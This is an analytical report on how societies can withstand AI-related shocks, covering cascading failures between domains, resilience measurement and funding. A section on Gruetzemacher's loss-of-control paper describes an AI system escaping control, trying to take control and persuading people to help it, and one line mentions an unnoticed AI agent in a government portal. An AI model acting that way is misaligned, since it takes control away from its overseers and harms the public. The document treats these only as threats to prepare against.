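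The colonoscopy study also suggested that experienced doctors can lose skill after using AI. A more serious concern is that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Researchers would have to follow trainees for years to find out, and AI would keep changing during that time. Losing a skill is not always harmful. Few people mind that calculators have made others worse at long division, because calculators are widely available.

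AI companions are already common among the young. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried one. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less with other people, but this may be because lonely people use it more. Neither study can show what happens to someone who grows up with a companion.

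The evidence on longer-term change is mostly opinion. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* reports that, in a 2026 survey of 386 experts, 45% thought people would have little or no resilience once AI was much more advanced. The loss of human agency worried them most. Their concern is a reason to collect data, since the survey measured only what experts expect.

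### How well the defences work

Provenance marks attach a secure record of its origin and edits to a photograph or video. Kevin Feng and colleagues tested such records on 595 people in 2023. The records made people more suspicious of deceptive media, but incomplete ones also made them doubt honest media. Few people see the records. In 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight social platforms, and only one told users it was artificial, in a description they had to click to find.

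Forgers can leave marks out or remove them, so marks are more useful to newsrooms and courts that need to prove their evidence is real than to someone scrolling through a feed. Labels may not do much to limit persuasion either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that telling people AI wrote a message doesn't make it less persuasive.

Crowd-sourced corrections have a clearer effect. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues studied about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed Community Notes. Once a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, which implies that roughly three quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note arrived. AI could draft notes sooner, but a note appears only after users who often disagree have rated it helpful, which takes time. Removing that requirement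 would speed up notes but make them easier for a swarm to manipulate.

Education helps a little. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about common manipulation techniques, and viewers got about 5% better at recognising them. But *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) warns that teaching people about deepfakes can also lead them to question legitimate content. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 reports a person reads are true, and a course leads her to reject another 10% of the false ones and another 2% of the true ones. She avoids five more falsehoods but wrongly rejects 19 more truths. Courses should therefore also teach people which sources to trust.

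Simon and Altay note that fact-checking reliably corrects false beliefs but seldom changes how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. It can still help maintain shared facts, because people can agree on what happened and vote differently.

Trusted news outlets may gain from the spread of fakes. Filipe Campante and colleagues showed readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* how hard it was to tell AI images from real photographs. The readers trusted all news sources less, including the paper itself, but visited its website 2.5% more often and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions over the next five months. People seem to value a reliable source more when they can't check things for themselves. But these readers already had a newspaper they relied on, and residents of towns where the local paper has closed would have to find a substitute.

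## How stress in one domain spreads to the others

Each domain relies on others, so stress in one usually adds stress elsewhere. For example, a newspaper can't correct a rumour during a blackout, and a hospital struggles to treat patients whose records it can't open. The strength of this effect is called coupling. When coupling is weak, most of the damage stays where it started, but when it is strong, a modest shock can grow into a disaster.

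### Five ways stress spreads

When something that several domains depend on fails, it can disrupt them all at once. In July 2022 the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its network for about a day. Debit-card payments stopped across the country, and some people couldn't reach the emergency services. The two services were largely separate, but both relied on Rogers. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted airlines and hospitals at the same time because both used the company's software.

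When one system fails, its work often moves to another that was coping. In May 2021 ransomware hit a group of hospitals in San Diego, and ambulances took patients elsewhere. Christian Dameff and colleagues found that ambulance arrivals rose 35% at two nearby emergency departments that hadn't been attacked, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled.

Some failures make it harder to respond to them. Many of Rogers' engineers used the company's own phones and internet service, so they couldn't easily contact each other while they looked for the fault.

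An emergency also gives attackers an opportunity. In March 2020, a day after the Czech government declared a Covid-19 emergency, a cyberattack made Brno University Hospital shut down its computers and postpone operations. The hospital ran one of the country's main Covid testing laboratories. Whether or not the attackers timed it deliberately, a hospital has more reason to pay a ransom during a pandemic.

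Finally, stress can feed back into the domain where it began, which is why strong coupling is so dangerous. For example, a power cut stops the pumps that deliver gas, and gas-fired power stations then have to shut down too.

Each mechanism needs a different defence. A second phone network protects against a shared dependency, while spare beds help with patients from another hospital.

Six domains have 30 possible one-way links, and nobody has measured them all on a common scale. The links in the table look the strongest, judging by past events and, in one case, by models:

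| From | To | How the stress spreads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-physical | Biological | Hospitals and water plants lose power or software | Observed, as in Texas in 2021 |
| Cyber-physical | Socio-economic | Firms can't make, ship or sell goods | Observed, as after NotPetya in 2017 |
| Biological | Socio-economic | Illness and precautions close workplaces | Observed in the Covid-19 pandemic |
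| Socio-economic | Institutional | Tax revenue falls as claims for help rise | Observed in many recessions |
| Institutional | Biological | Officials delay or obstruct treatment | Observed, as in South Africa's AIDS epidemic |
| Military | Cyber-physical | Armies bomb or hack power and communications | Observed in Ukraine since 2022 |
| Military | Biological | Smoke from burning cities ruins harvests | Modelled only |
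| Epistemic-cultural | Biological | People refuse vaccines or ignore warnings | Observed, but the size is disputed |
| Epistemic-cultural | Institutional | People reject court rulings or election results | Observed, but hard to separate from other causes |

Cyber-physical failures spread fastest, because losing electricity or communications affects nearly everyone within hours. Institutional failures make it easier for stress to spread between many of the other domains, because governments organise most of the response to other emergencies.

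### A model with two domains

Suppose a shock adds 10 units of stress to one domain. A second domain takes on half of the first's stress, and the first takes on 0.4 of the second's. The second domain therefore starts with 5 units and adds 2 to the first, raising it to 12. That adds one more unit to the second, which adds another 0.4 to the first. The additions shrink each time, and stress settles at 12.5 in the first domain and 6.25 in the second.

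In general, let *s* be the shock, *a* the coupling from the first domain to the second, and *b* the coupling back. The final levels *x* and *y* must satisfy

x = s + by and y = ax

which gives

x = s / (1 − ab) and y = as / (1 − ab)

The product *ab* is the share of the first domain's stress that comes back to it after each round trip. The same shock of 10 has very different results as that product rises:

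| Coupling out (*a*) | Coupling back (*b*) | Product | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 35.7 | 32.1 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.00 | Does not settle | Does not settle |

When the product reaches 1, the stress keeps growing, like the selling in the model of the flash crash.

In the model's strongly coupled case that still settles, halving the shock would halve the stress, to 17.9 in the first domain and 16.1 in the second. Halving the coupling from the first domain to the second, from 0.9 to 0.45, would reduce stress further, to 15.6 and 7.0. In the weakly coupled case, preventing the shock helps the first domain much more than cutting the link does. These results suggest that a planner needs at least a rough idea of the coupling before choosing which measure to fund.

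Even weak links among six domains can add up. If each domain passed 10% of its stress to each of the other five, a shock of 10 units would produce 20 units of stress in total. At 15% the total would be 40 units, and at 20% it would keep growing without limit.

All these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a great deal. There is no common unit for measuring stress in a hospital and in a court. Real couplings change during a crisis, as people switch suppliers or run out of fuel. The model has no repair crews. It also treats a large shock as a bigger version of a small one, whereas many systems absorb stress well up to a limit and then fail abruptly.

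### Why dependent networks can fail suddenly

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) explains how such an abrupt failure can happen, using a model of two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the communication nodes that control them. Each node is paired with one in the other network, and if either fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network.

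Suppose some power stations fail at random. The communication nodes that depend on them fail too, which cuts other nodes off from the main body of the communication network. The power stations that relied on those nodes then shut down, which may cut off still more stations. The failures stop spreading when a connected core survives in both networks, or when only fragments are left.

If links are random and each node has four on average, the equations give these results:

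| Nodes that fail at first | Still working in an isolated network | Still working if two networks depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | None |

An isolated network of this kind shrinks gradually and falls apart only after losing 75% of its nodes. The dependent pair collapses completely at a threshold of 38.6%, although about 31% of its nodes are still working just before that point. An operator who extrapolated from the first three rows would expect a substantial share of the nodes to survive the next failure.

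A single network with a few very well-connected hubs usually survives random failures better than one without, because most failures hit minor nodes. Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for networks that depend on each other, where a major hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other that is easily cut off. A design that protects a system on its own can therefore weaken it once it is connected to another.

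In the model, every node depends on the other network, and there are no batteries or repairs. Three of the researchers behind it later showed that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network. This is a strong argument for backup generators, since each one removes a dependency.

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003, but it is a doubtful example. They matched each internet server to the nearest power station on a map. Official investigators attributed the blackout to overloaded power lines from Switzerland, the first of which had touched a tree. Italy's grid collapsed about two and a half minutes after losing its links to the rest of Europe, and the investigators could explain the collapse without internet server failures.

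### Texas, February 2021

The Texas blackout is a better-documented case of two systems, gas and electricity, damaging each other. In February 2021 severe cold froze equipment at power stations and gas wells while people turned up their heating. On 15 February ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, began cutting customers off to prevent a collapse. The cuts eventually reached 20,000 megawatts. The grid's frequency stayed dangerously low for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, power stations would have begun disconnecting automatically, and restoring the grid might have taken weeks.

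Some of the power cuts made the shortage worse. Many gas companies had not registered their sites as essential, so those sites lost electricity too. Federal regulators later attributed about a fifth of the fall in gas production to power losses, from the cuts or from fallen lines. They also blamed gas supply problems for 27% of the failures at power stations.

More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days. Water plants failed or lost pressure, and around 14 million people had to boil their tap water. The state counted 246 deaths. One large electricity cooperative went bankrupt after ERCOT billed it for about $2 billion.

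The feedback occurred but did not keep growing. ERCOT kept the grid running by deliberately shifting harm to customers, cutting their power. That was probably the right decision, though it shows how a record of grid stability can leave out people's losses. Texas then changed its law to require important gas sites to register and prepare for cold weather.

Connections between systems can also help them cope with stress. El Paso, which is on a different grid, had only brief outages. It had winterised its power stations after a freeze in 2011, and it could draw power from neighbouring grids.

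### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya began in a Ukrainian accounting program and reached companies around the world within hours. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days. Its staff booked cargo by hand in the meantime, and its chairman said volumes fell only 20%. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut had taken its office in Ghana offline, which preserved an intact copy of data the company needed to rebuild its network.

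The NotPetya cyberattack reached the biological domain through the drug company Merck, which couldn't make enough of its vaccine against human papillomavirus. Merck borrowed doses from a stockpile the US government had funded years earlier, which kept the shortage from becoming a public health problem.

Most of NotPetya's economic harm fell on companies it never infected. Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva estimated that the infected companies' customers lost about four times as much profit as the infected companies themselves. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost more, while those with cash or bank credit coped better. If this ratio is treated as a coupling of 4 in the two-domain model, stress still settles as long as less than a quarter of it comes back, and bank credit probably helped to keep it from coming back.

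### Covid-19

The pandemic's effects spread further than those of either failure. The World Health Organization estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. World output fell about 3% in 2020, and US unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months.

Some of the stress returned to the biological domain. In 2021, 25 million children missed at least one dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, 6 million more than in 2019. Clinics had closed or moved staff to Covid-19 work, and some parents stayed away.

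Other feedback helped people. Closing shops and offices hurt the economy but reduced infections, which is a negative coupling in the two-domain model. If the second domain reduced stress in the first by 0.4 times its own level, instead of increasing it by that amount, a shock of 10 to the first domain would leave stress at 8.3 in the first and 4.2 in the second once the model settled.

Governments also kept job losses from raising poverty as they usually do. In the US, poverty fell by 2.6 percentage points in 2020, to 9.1%, on the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts government benefits. The benefits later added to inflation, which reached 9.1% in the US by June 2022, though economists still argue over how much of it came from government spending and how much from supply chain disruptions and the war in Ukraine.

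### Famine after a nuclear war

The largest cascade in the literature has never happened. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled how soot from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the climate and reduce crops, livestock and fish catches. They then estimated how many people would have no food two years later:

| War | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
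| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, hunger threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill, and most of the people at risk of hunger live in countries that took no part in the war.

These projections depend heavily on two assumptions. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, which is plausible in a panic, though governments could choose otherwise. They also assumed that a given amount of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war in 2018 and found that most of the soot would stay too low to change the climate for long. Even if the true toll were a tenth of the estimate, a military failure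 would still do much of its damage through the food supply.

### What research on polycrisis has found

Some researchers think the world is already in such a cascade. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) defines a global polycrisis as a causal entanglement of crises in several global systems that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. Together, the crises cause different, and usually worse, harms than each would alone.

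In their account, a crisis needs a slow stress and a fast trigger. Before 2008, banks had built up opaque investments and large debts to one another. The failure of Lehman Brothers then set off a chain of defaults. Without the earlier build-up, a bankruptcy of that size would have done much less harm. This resembles Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk.

Lawrence and colleagues think crises are growing larger, arriving faster and increasingly happening together. They blame dense connections and growing sameness, as companies around the world adopt the same software, crops and financial products. But they admit that exactly how today's crises are connected remains unclear. They also criticise the World Economic Forum's maps of global risk, which rely on surveys and show which risks people expect to occur together rather than which risks cause others.

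The best count so far only partly supports the claim that shocks increasingly coincide. *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier et al., 2025) traced sudden shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. Shocks increasingly coincided until 2000, especially conflicts, climate disasters and technological disruptions. After that, the trend levelled off or reversed in every region.

This counts against the idea that crises have become steadily more entangled, but doesn't refute it. The data stop just before Covid-19, and two shocks can coincide without either causing the other. *Understanding Polycrisis* describes a perhaps more useful criticism, that crises often lead to new solutions and more cooperation. Texas's new rules for gas sites are a modest example, and Ukraine is a much larger one.

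### Why Ukraine's institutions did not break

Russia attacked Ukraine in several domains at once. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the invasion, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some used by Ukraine's armed forces. From October 2022, missiles and drones repeatedly struck the power system. Ukraine's economy shrank by 29% in 2022. In December 2023, a cyberattack cut off service from Kyivstar, a mobile phone company with about 24 million subscribers.

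Banks stayed open, officials paid salaries and pensions, and parliament kept passing laws. The economy grew by about 5% in 2023. A model with strong, fixed couplings between domains would have predicted a collapse.

One reason is that Ukrainians had cut or replaced important links before they failed. A week before the invasion, parliament allowed state bodies to store data in foreign cloud services. PrivatBank, the largest bank, moved its systems abroad within about 45 days, so a missile that hit its data centre could no longer erase customers' accounts. Hours before the invasion, engineers disconnected the power grid from Russia's for a planned test. They never reconnected it, and three weeks later they joined it to the European grid, which let Ukraine import some electricity when its own power stations were damaged.

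Ukraine also had practice, because hackers had cut power there in 2015 and 2016, and the NotPetya malware had hit it harder than any other country. Repair crews knew how to restore substations by hand, and they kept doing so under fire. Local governments, which had gained money and powers in reforms after 2014, could act without waiting for Kyiv.

Outside help may have mattered most. Foreign governments and lenders provided more than $30 billion for Ukraine's budget in 2022 and over $40 billion in 2023. Without this money, the fall in tax revenue would soon have left the government unable to pay soldiers, teachers and doctors. Foreign companies supplied satellite terminals and cybersecurity staff, and European utilities sent transformers.

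Some of the war's stress still spread to other domains. Ukraine has postponed elections under martial law, and millions of people have left the country. In July 2025 parliament weakened two anti-corruption agencies, then restored their independence nine days later after street protests and pressure from the European Union. The protests are better evidence of working institutions than salaries paid on time, because an authoritarian state can also pay its staff.

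Some of the stress also spread beyond Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine had together supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, and an international index of food prices hit a record in March 2022. A deal brokered by the United Nations and Turkey let almost 33 million tonnes of grain and other food leave Ukrainian ports before Russia withdrew from it after a year.

So Ukraine's experience shows that the couplings between domains depend partly on what people do, and that people can weaken them even during a war. It is less reassuring about a shock that hits every country at once, because in a severe pandemic or a worldwide software failure, the countries that sent Ukraine money and transformers would need them at home.

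### Does AI strengthen the links or weaken them?

Most claims about how AI affects the coupling between domains are projections. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources on AI and critical infrastructure, found only 23 that dealt with failures spreading between systems, and called the evidence sparse.

AI could strengthen the coupling between domains if they rely on the same models, because one flaw could then affect domains that used to fail separately. At least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by early 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), though adoption probably remained below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Places with low adoption miss some of AI's benefits but would be less exposed if a popular model failed.

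AI also ties computing more closely to electricity. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that data centres' demand for power will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030. If grid operators come to rely on AI in those data centres, the two systems will depend on each other in the way Buldyrev and colleagues warned about.

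In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused several brief dips in voltage, and about 60 data centres switched to backup power to protect their equipment. The grid suddenly lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. No AI was involved, but the incident fits a concern that Thapa and colleagues raise about AI, which is that several protective systems, each working as designed, can amplify a disturbance by reacting in the same way.

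Thapa and colleagues also expect AI to spread failures faster than people can intervene. This is least worrying for power grids, where cascades already take minutes or less and automatic equipment handles most of the response, and more worrying where people used to have hours, as in hospital ordering or the response to a cyberattack. In the strongly coupled example that settles at 35.7, the first domain's stress is only 17.2 after one round. Someone who cuts the link after an hour prevents about half of the eventual stress if each round takes an hour, but almost none if each round takes a minute.

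AI could also weaken the links between domains. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI forecasting model since February 2025, and says it beats the conventional model by up to 20% on some measures. Earlier warnings give utilities more time to prepare, but they help only if the work can be done in time. ERCOT warned of extreme cold a week before the Texas blackouts, which was too late to winterise power stations and gas wells.

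Coordination may be the better opportunity for using AI. *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models for Rapid, Multi-scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a system for energy crises in which a language model connects separate models of the oil market, trade, shipping and water. It feeds the results of one model into the next, which analysts otherwise do slowly by hand. Linking the models could reveal, for example, that a plan to save fuel would leave a port without power. The system passes the numbers on unchanged and records where each came from, so an analyst can trace a mistake. But it might not help ministers make better decisions, and if every government used it, they might all overlook the same link between sectors.

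AI's benefits and harms may also fall on different organisations. Suppose a power company uses AI to predict faults, which cuts a shock from 10 to 7, but the hospitals it supplies adopt the same AI, which raises their coupling to the company from 0.5 to 0.8. If the company's coupling to the hospitals stays at 0.4, the company's stress falls from 12.5 to 10.3, while the hospitals' stress rises from 6.25 to 8.2. The company would reasonably call the project a success, but the hospitals might not notice their added risk until both systems failed.

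## Whether resilience can be measured and is being built

To notice risks before anything fails, someone has to measure how well hospitals, utilities and governments would cope. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from disaster planning for this purpose in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They first decide which qualities should make a country resilient to AI, then choose a measurable indicator for each.

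Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as poverty or heavy reliance on online services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use during and just after a shock, such as emergency teams and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over years, such as training more security specialists.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, using public data. These are some of the results for cyberattacks:

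| Group | Indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | People using the internet | 97% |
| Vulnerability | Firms with ten or more staff that had a cyber incident | 30.5%, compared with an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | National response centre | Open 24 hours a day |
| Coping capacity | Software developers on GitHub, as a stand-in for security staff | 1.8 million, 19th in the world |
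| Adaptive capacity | Businesses that say they take preventive measures | 70% |
| Adaptive capacity | Rank in a United Nations agency's cybersecurity index | Top tier |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies that met required security practices in 2024 | 15% |

Some of these measures are rough proxies. Most GitHub users aren't security specialists, and a high rate of incidents may partly mean that firms are good at detecting them. Gandhi and colleagues didn't combine the results into a score, because they had no definition of adequate resilience to compare Australia with.

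The last two rows show that the government of a top-tier country mostly failed to meet its own requirements. In 2026 that government failed to notice an AI agent in its Medicare portal, which suggests that the 15% figure was more informative than the top-tier ranking, though one breach is weak evidence.

### What a good average can hide

A high rank may only mean that other countries are doing worse. In a 2021 index of health security, Australia ranked second for its oversight of risky research with a score of 50%, even though it didn't require companies to screen DNA orders. The 2019 edition had ranked the United States first and Britain second for overall preparedness, and both then had more Covid-19 deaths per person than many lower-ranked countries.

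Averages can also conceal one weak link. Suppose recovery from a cyberattack depends on five things: detecting it, isolating it, having clean backups, having trained staff, and being able to reach those staff when the network is down. If each works or fails independently, two countries might compare like this:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each of the first four works | 90% | 70% |
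| Chance that staff can be reached | 10% | 70% |
| Average | 74% | 70% |
| Chance that all five work | 6.6% | 17% |

Country A has the higher average, but country B is more than twice as likely to recover. If A raised its weakest figure to 30% by buying satellite phones, its average would rise by only four points, but its chance of recovery would triple.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success is right only when every step is necessary. If a water utility has a 70% chance of restoring its computers and an independent 70% chance of running the pumps by hand, it has a 91% chance of managing at least one. An index therefore needs to record which measures can replace each other. A drill will often reveal the weakest step even if the index omits it.

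National scores also poorly reflect dependence on foreign suppliers. The CrowdStrike outage cost Australia more than A$1 billion, and better Australian emergency planning could not have prevented the faulty update.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such assessments when deciding how strict a model's safeguards should be. That seems risky if it means weaker safeguards in well-prepared countries, since a criminal in one country can attack another. So far the framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues left out loss of control because the available definitions weren't precise enough to assess. They also left over-reliance on AI and lost skills to later work, so the framework can't yet be used to test the gradual view of the danger.

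### Whether the measures work

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against harm from AI. Many measures are at an early stage, and others lack systematic evaluation. The examples in their report, such as offline backups and medical stockpiles, come from dealing with other kinds of harm.

The value of that older evidence depends on what AI changes. An offline backup can restore a hospital's files whether a person or an AI system wrote the ransomware, but a course that teaches people to recognise fake photographs may be useless against next year's fakes. The lack of evidence is therefore more worrying for defences that rely on spotting an attack than for those that help people carry on afterwards.

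Governments could get better evidence fairly cheaply by introducing measures in stages. If a programme can help 200 small water utilities over two years, officials could randomly choose which 100 to help first, then hire testers to try to break into all 200 at the end of the first year. If the testers got into 40 of the 100 that had been helped and 60 of the others, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The utilities still waiting would lose little, because the programme couldn't have reached all 200 in the first year.

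### Resilience as a national advantage

Governments might invest more in resilience if they thought it would help them compete. Jackson (2026) argues that it would, in a paper for RAND called *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices. If AI accidents become inevitable in this way, he says, a country's success will depend on the benefits of AI minus the damage, added up over many years.

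Jackson illustrates this with a country that gets advanced AI first and a runner-up that gets it later but suffers 5% less damage. Let *B* be the yearly benefit, *C* the leader's yearly cost from accidents and disruption, and *T* the runner-up's delay in years. The runner-up catches up when

(B − C)t = (B − 0.95C)(t − T)

which gives

t = T(B − 0.95C) / 0.05C

He gives no numbers beyond the 5%, but they make a large difference. With a yearly benefit of 100 and a two-year delay:

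| Leader's yearly cost | Time until the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|
| 20 | 162 years |
| 50 | 42 years |
| 90 | 6.4 years |

If the harm rises to 102, the leader loses 2 units a year while the runner-up gains 3.1. So a small advantage in resilience matters a great deal if AI does almost as much harm as good, but very little if the harm is modest. Jackson expects resilience to matter most in the worse scenarios.

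The example leaves out the cost of resilience. When the leader's cost is 90, the runner-up saves 4.5 units a year, so a resilience programme that cost more than that would wipe out the runner-up's advantage. It also assumes that the leader won't use its lead to stop others from catching up, as Kokotajlo fears it will. Still, Jackson gives governments a selfish reason to prepare, and he found that neither the American nor the Chinese national AI strategy treats managing AI risk as being in the country's own interest.

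### Preparing for a deliberate shutdown

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers what would happen if a government had to switch off essential infrastructure to stop an AI system that nobody controlled. Most emergency plans assume the opposite, that someone is trying to keep the power on. Gruetzemacher thinks societies need to prepare for both the AI incident and the damage done by the shutdown.

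Preparing for a loss of control over AI means making sure that people could regain it, even if they had to sacrifice a great deal. For example, engineers could design power systems so that people always keep physical control of them. Gruetzemacher argues that people wouldn't need to outsmart a superintelligence if they relied on physical and mathematical limits that it couldn't get around. But someone would have to list every way that control could become impossible to regain. He admits that this would take a lot of expert work and that it isn't clear who could manage it. An AI system might also persuade people to help it.

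Preparing for the shutdown means keeping people supplied with food, medicine and enough power to survive. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on that research.

These preparations could also change whether leaders order a shutdown. Suppose they expect an uncontrolled AI system to do 1,000 units of harm and a shutdown to do 200. If a shutdown would certainly work, it is worth ordering when the chance that the threat is real exceeds 20%. If stockpiles and local generators cut the shutdown's harm to 50 units, the threshold falls to 5%. Gruetzemacher regards the lower threshold as an advantage, partly because a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from trying to take control.

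At a threshold of 5%, however, as many as 19 in 20 shutdowns could be false alarms. A government that wanted to silence protesters would also find it easier to cut off their communications. Legislatures should therefore decide in advance who can order a shutdown, how long it can last and who can end it.

### Who pays for resilience

Gruetzemacher expects building resilience to be politically easier than slowing AI development. That is probably true, but a stockpile can go unfunded even when few people oppose it.

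One reason firms underinvest in resilience is that most of the benefits go to other people. Suppose a software supplier could spend $1 million on security and prevent $5 million of expected damage, of which only $300,000 would fall on the supplier. Society would gain $4 million, but the supplier would lose $700,000. A subsidy could cover the supplier's loss, or the law could make it pay for damage to its customers. Jackson adds that a firm may not bother to protect itself if a careless neighbour's network would expose it anyway. Insurers could reward careful firms with lower premiums, but he warns that they may struggle to price AI risks.

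Spare capacity also looks like waste until someone needs it. Suppose a reserve costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $60 million loss in a disaster with a 5% chance of happening each year. It prevents an average of $3 million in losses a year. But a minister who abolishes it has an 81% chance of getting through a four-year term without the disaster, and can claim to have saved $4 million. California bought mobile hospitals after 2006, stopped paying to maintain them during a budget crisis in 2011, and no longer had them when Covid-19 arrived.

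Jackson sees the same problem with AI. If a power company replaces a manual system with AI, keeping the manual system usable costs money and may offset some of the savings that justified the change.

### When one domain's protection harms another

Some measures would have drawbacks besides their financial cost. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, so that criminals could not hide their communications. Courts and the government later rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking and shopping. Keeping the restrictions might have helped the police, but it would have made everyone's data easier to steal.

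Controls on speech can be dangerous even when they are meant to protect public health. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for making "false comments" after he warned colleagues about a new illness, but he was right that a dangerous disease was spreading. A law against false claims about AI-made fakes or cyberattacks could likewise silence an engineer who had correctly reported one.

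Surveillance is a harder case because early detection is so valuable. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI systems that help officials analyse large amounts of data could also help them control citizens. Planners can often limit this risk by choosing a less intrusive tool. For example, sewage testing can cover a whole town while revealing very little about any one resident, unlike monitoring people's messages for signs of illness.

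Defensive research can also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Funders therefore have a reason to prefer tools that are hard to misuse, as Buterin recommends.

### Pledges and spending

The largest sum promised for AI resilience comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion that year on health, AI resilience, jobs and community programmes. At $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

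The OpenAI Foundation's past spending was much smaller. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation paid out about $7.6 million in 2024, and that a later programme gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits in 2025. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says another $50 million is going to 163 nonprofits for community services, the arts and local journalism. Local journalism may help people agree on facts, but most of this money isn't for protection against AI. The foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI, so a crash in AI shares could shrink its budget.

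OpenAI itself committed a separate $1 billion in September 2026 to help operators of essential services in the United States defend against cyberattacks. The commitment includes training and technical help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). But The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the $1 billion as subsidised access to OpenAI's own tools. Such access could be very useful to a large power company, but a small water utility may have nobody to use the tools or fix the weaknesses they find.

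The other sums are much smaller:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting societal systems | Awarded |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects | Announced |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Marking AI-made media and educating the public | Joint fund |
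| Founders Pledge | $156,770 | Research on how the US government detects and responds to AI threats | Grant made |

The first three rows come from Bengio and colleagues, who compare sums like these with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The last row comes from Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks*, which argues that philanthropists have neglected resilience in favour of preventing unsafe AI from being released.

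These figures leave out public programmes that are not labelled as AI resilience or are still at the research stage. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Nora Ammann works, funds research on mathematical guarantees for AI used in critical systems. The research could eventually make power grids safer, but operators can't rely on it yet.

The Nordic countries have done more to build resilience, although they were preparing for war rather than AI. Under what they call total defence, civilians, companies and local authorities have roles in a crisis alongside the armed forces. Swedish officials advise households to keep food, water and cash at home, which would help in the kind of shutdown Gruetzemacher describes. Sweden ran down many of its emergency stocks after the Cold War and is now rebuilding them. Finland kept its stocks of grain, fuel and medical supplies, and pays for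 them with an energy levy that goes into a fund outside the ordinary budget. This makes it harder for ministers to save money by cutting reserves that haven't been needed recently.
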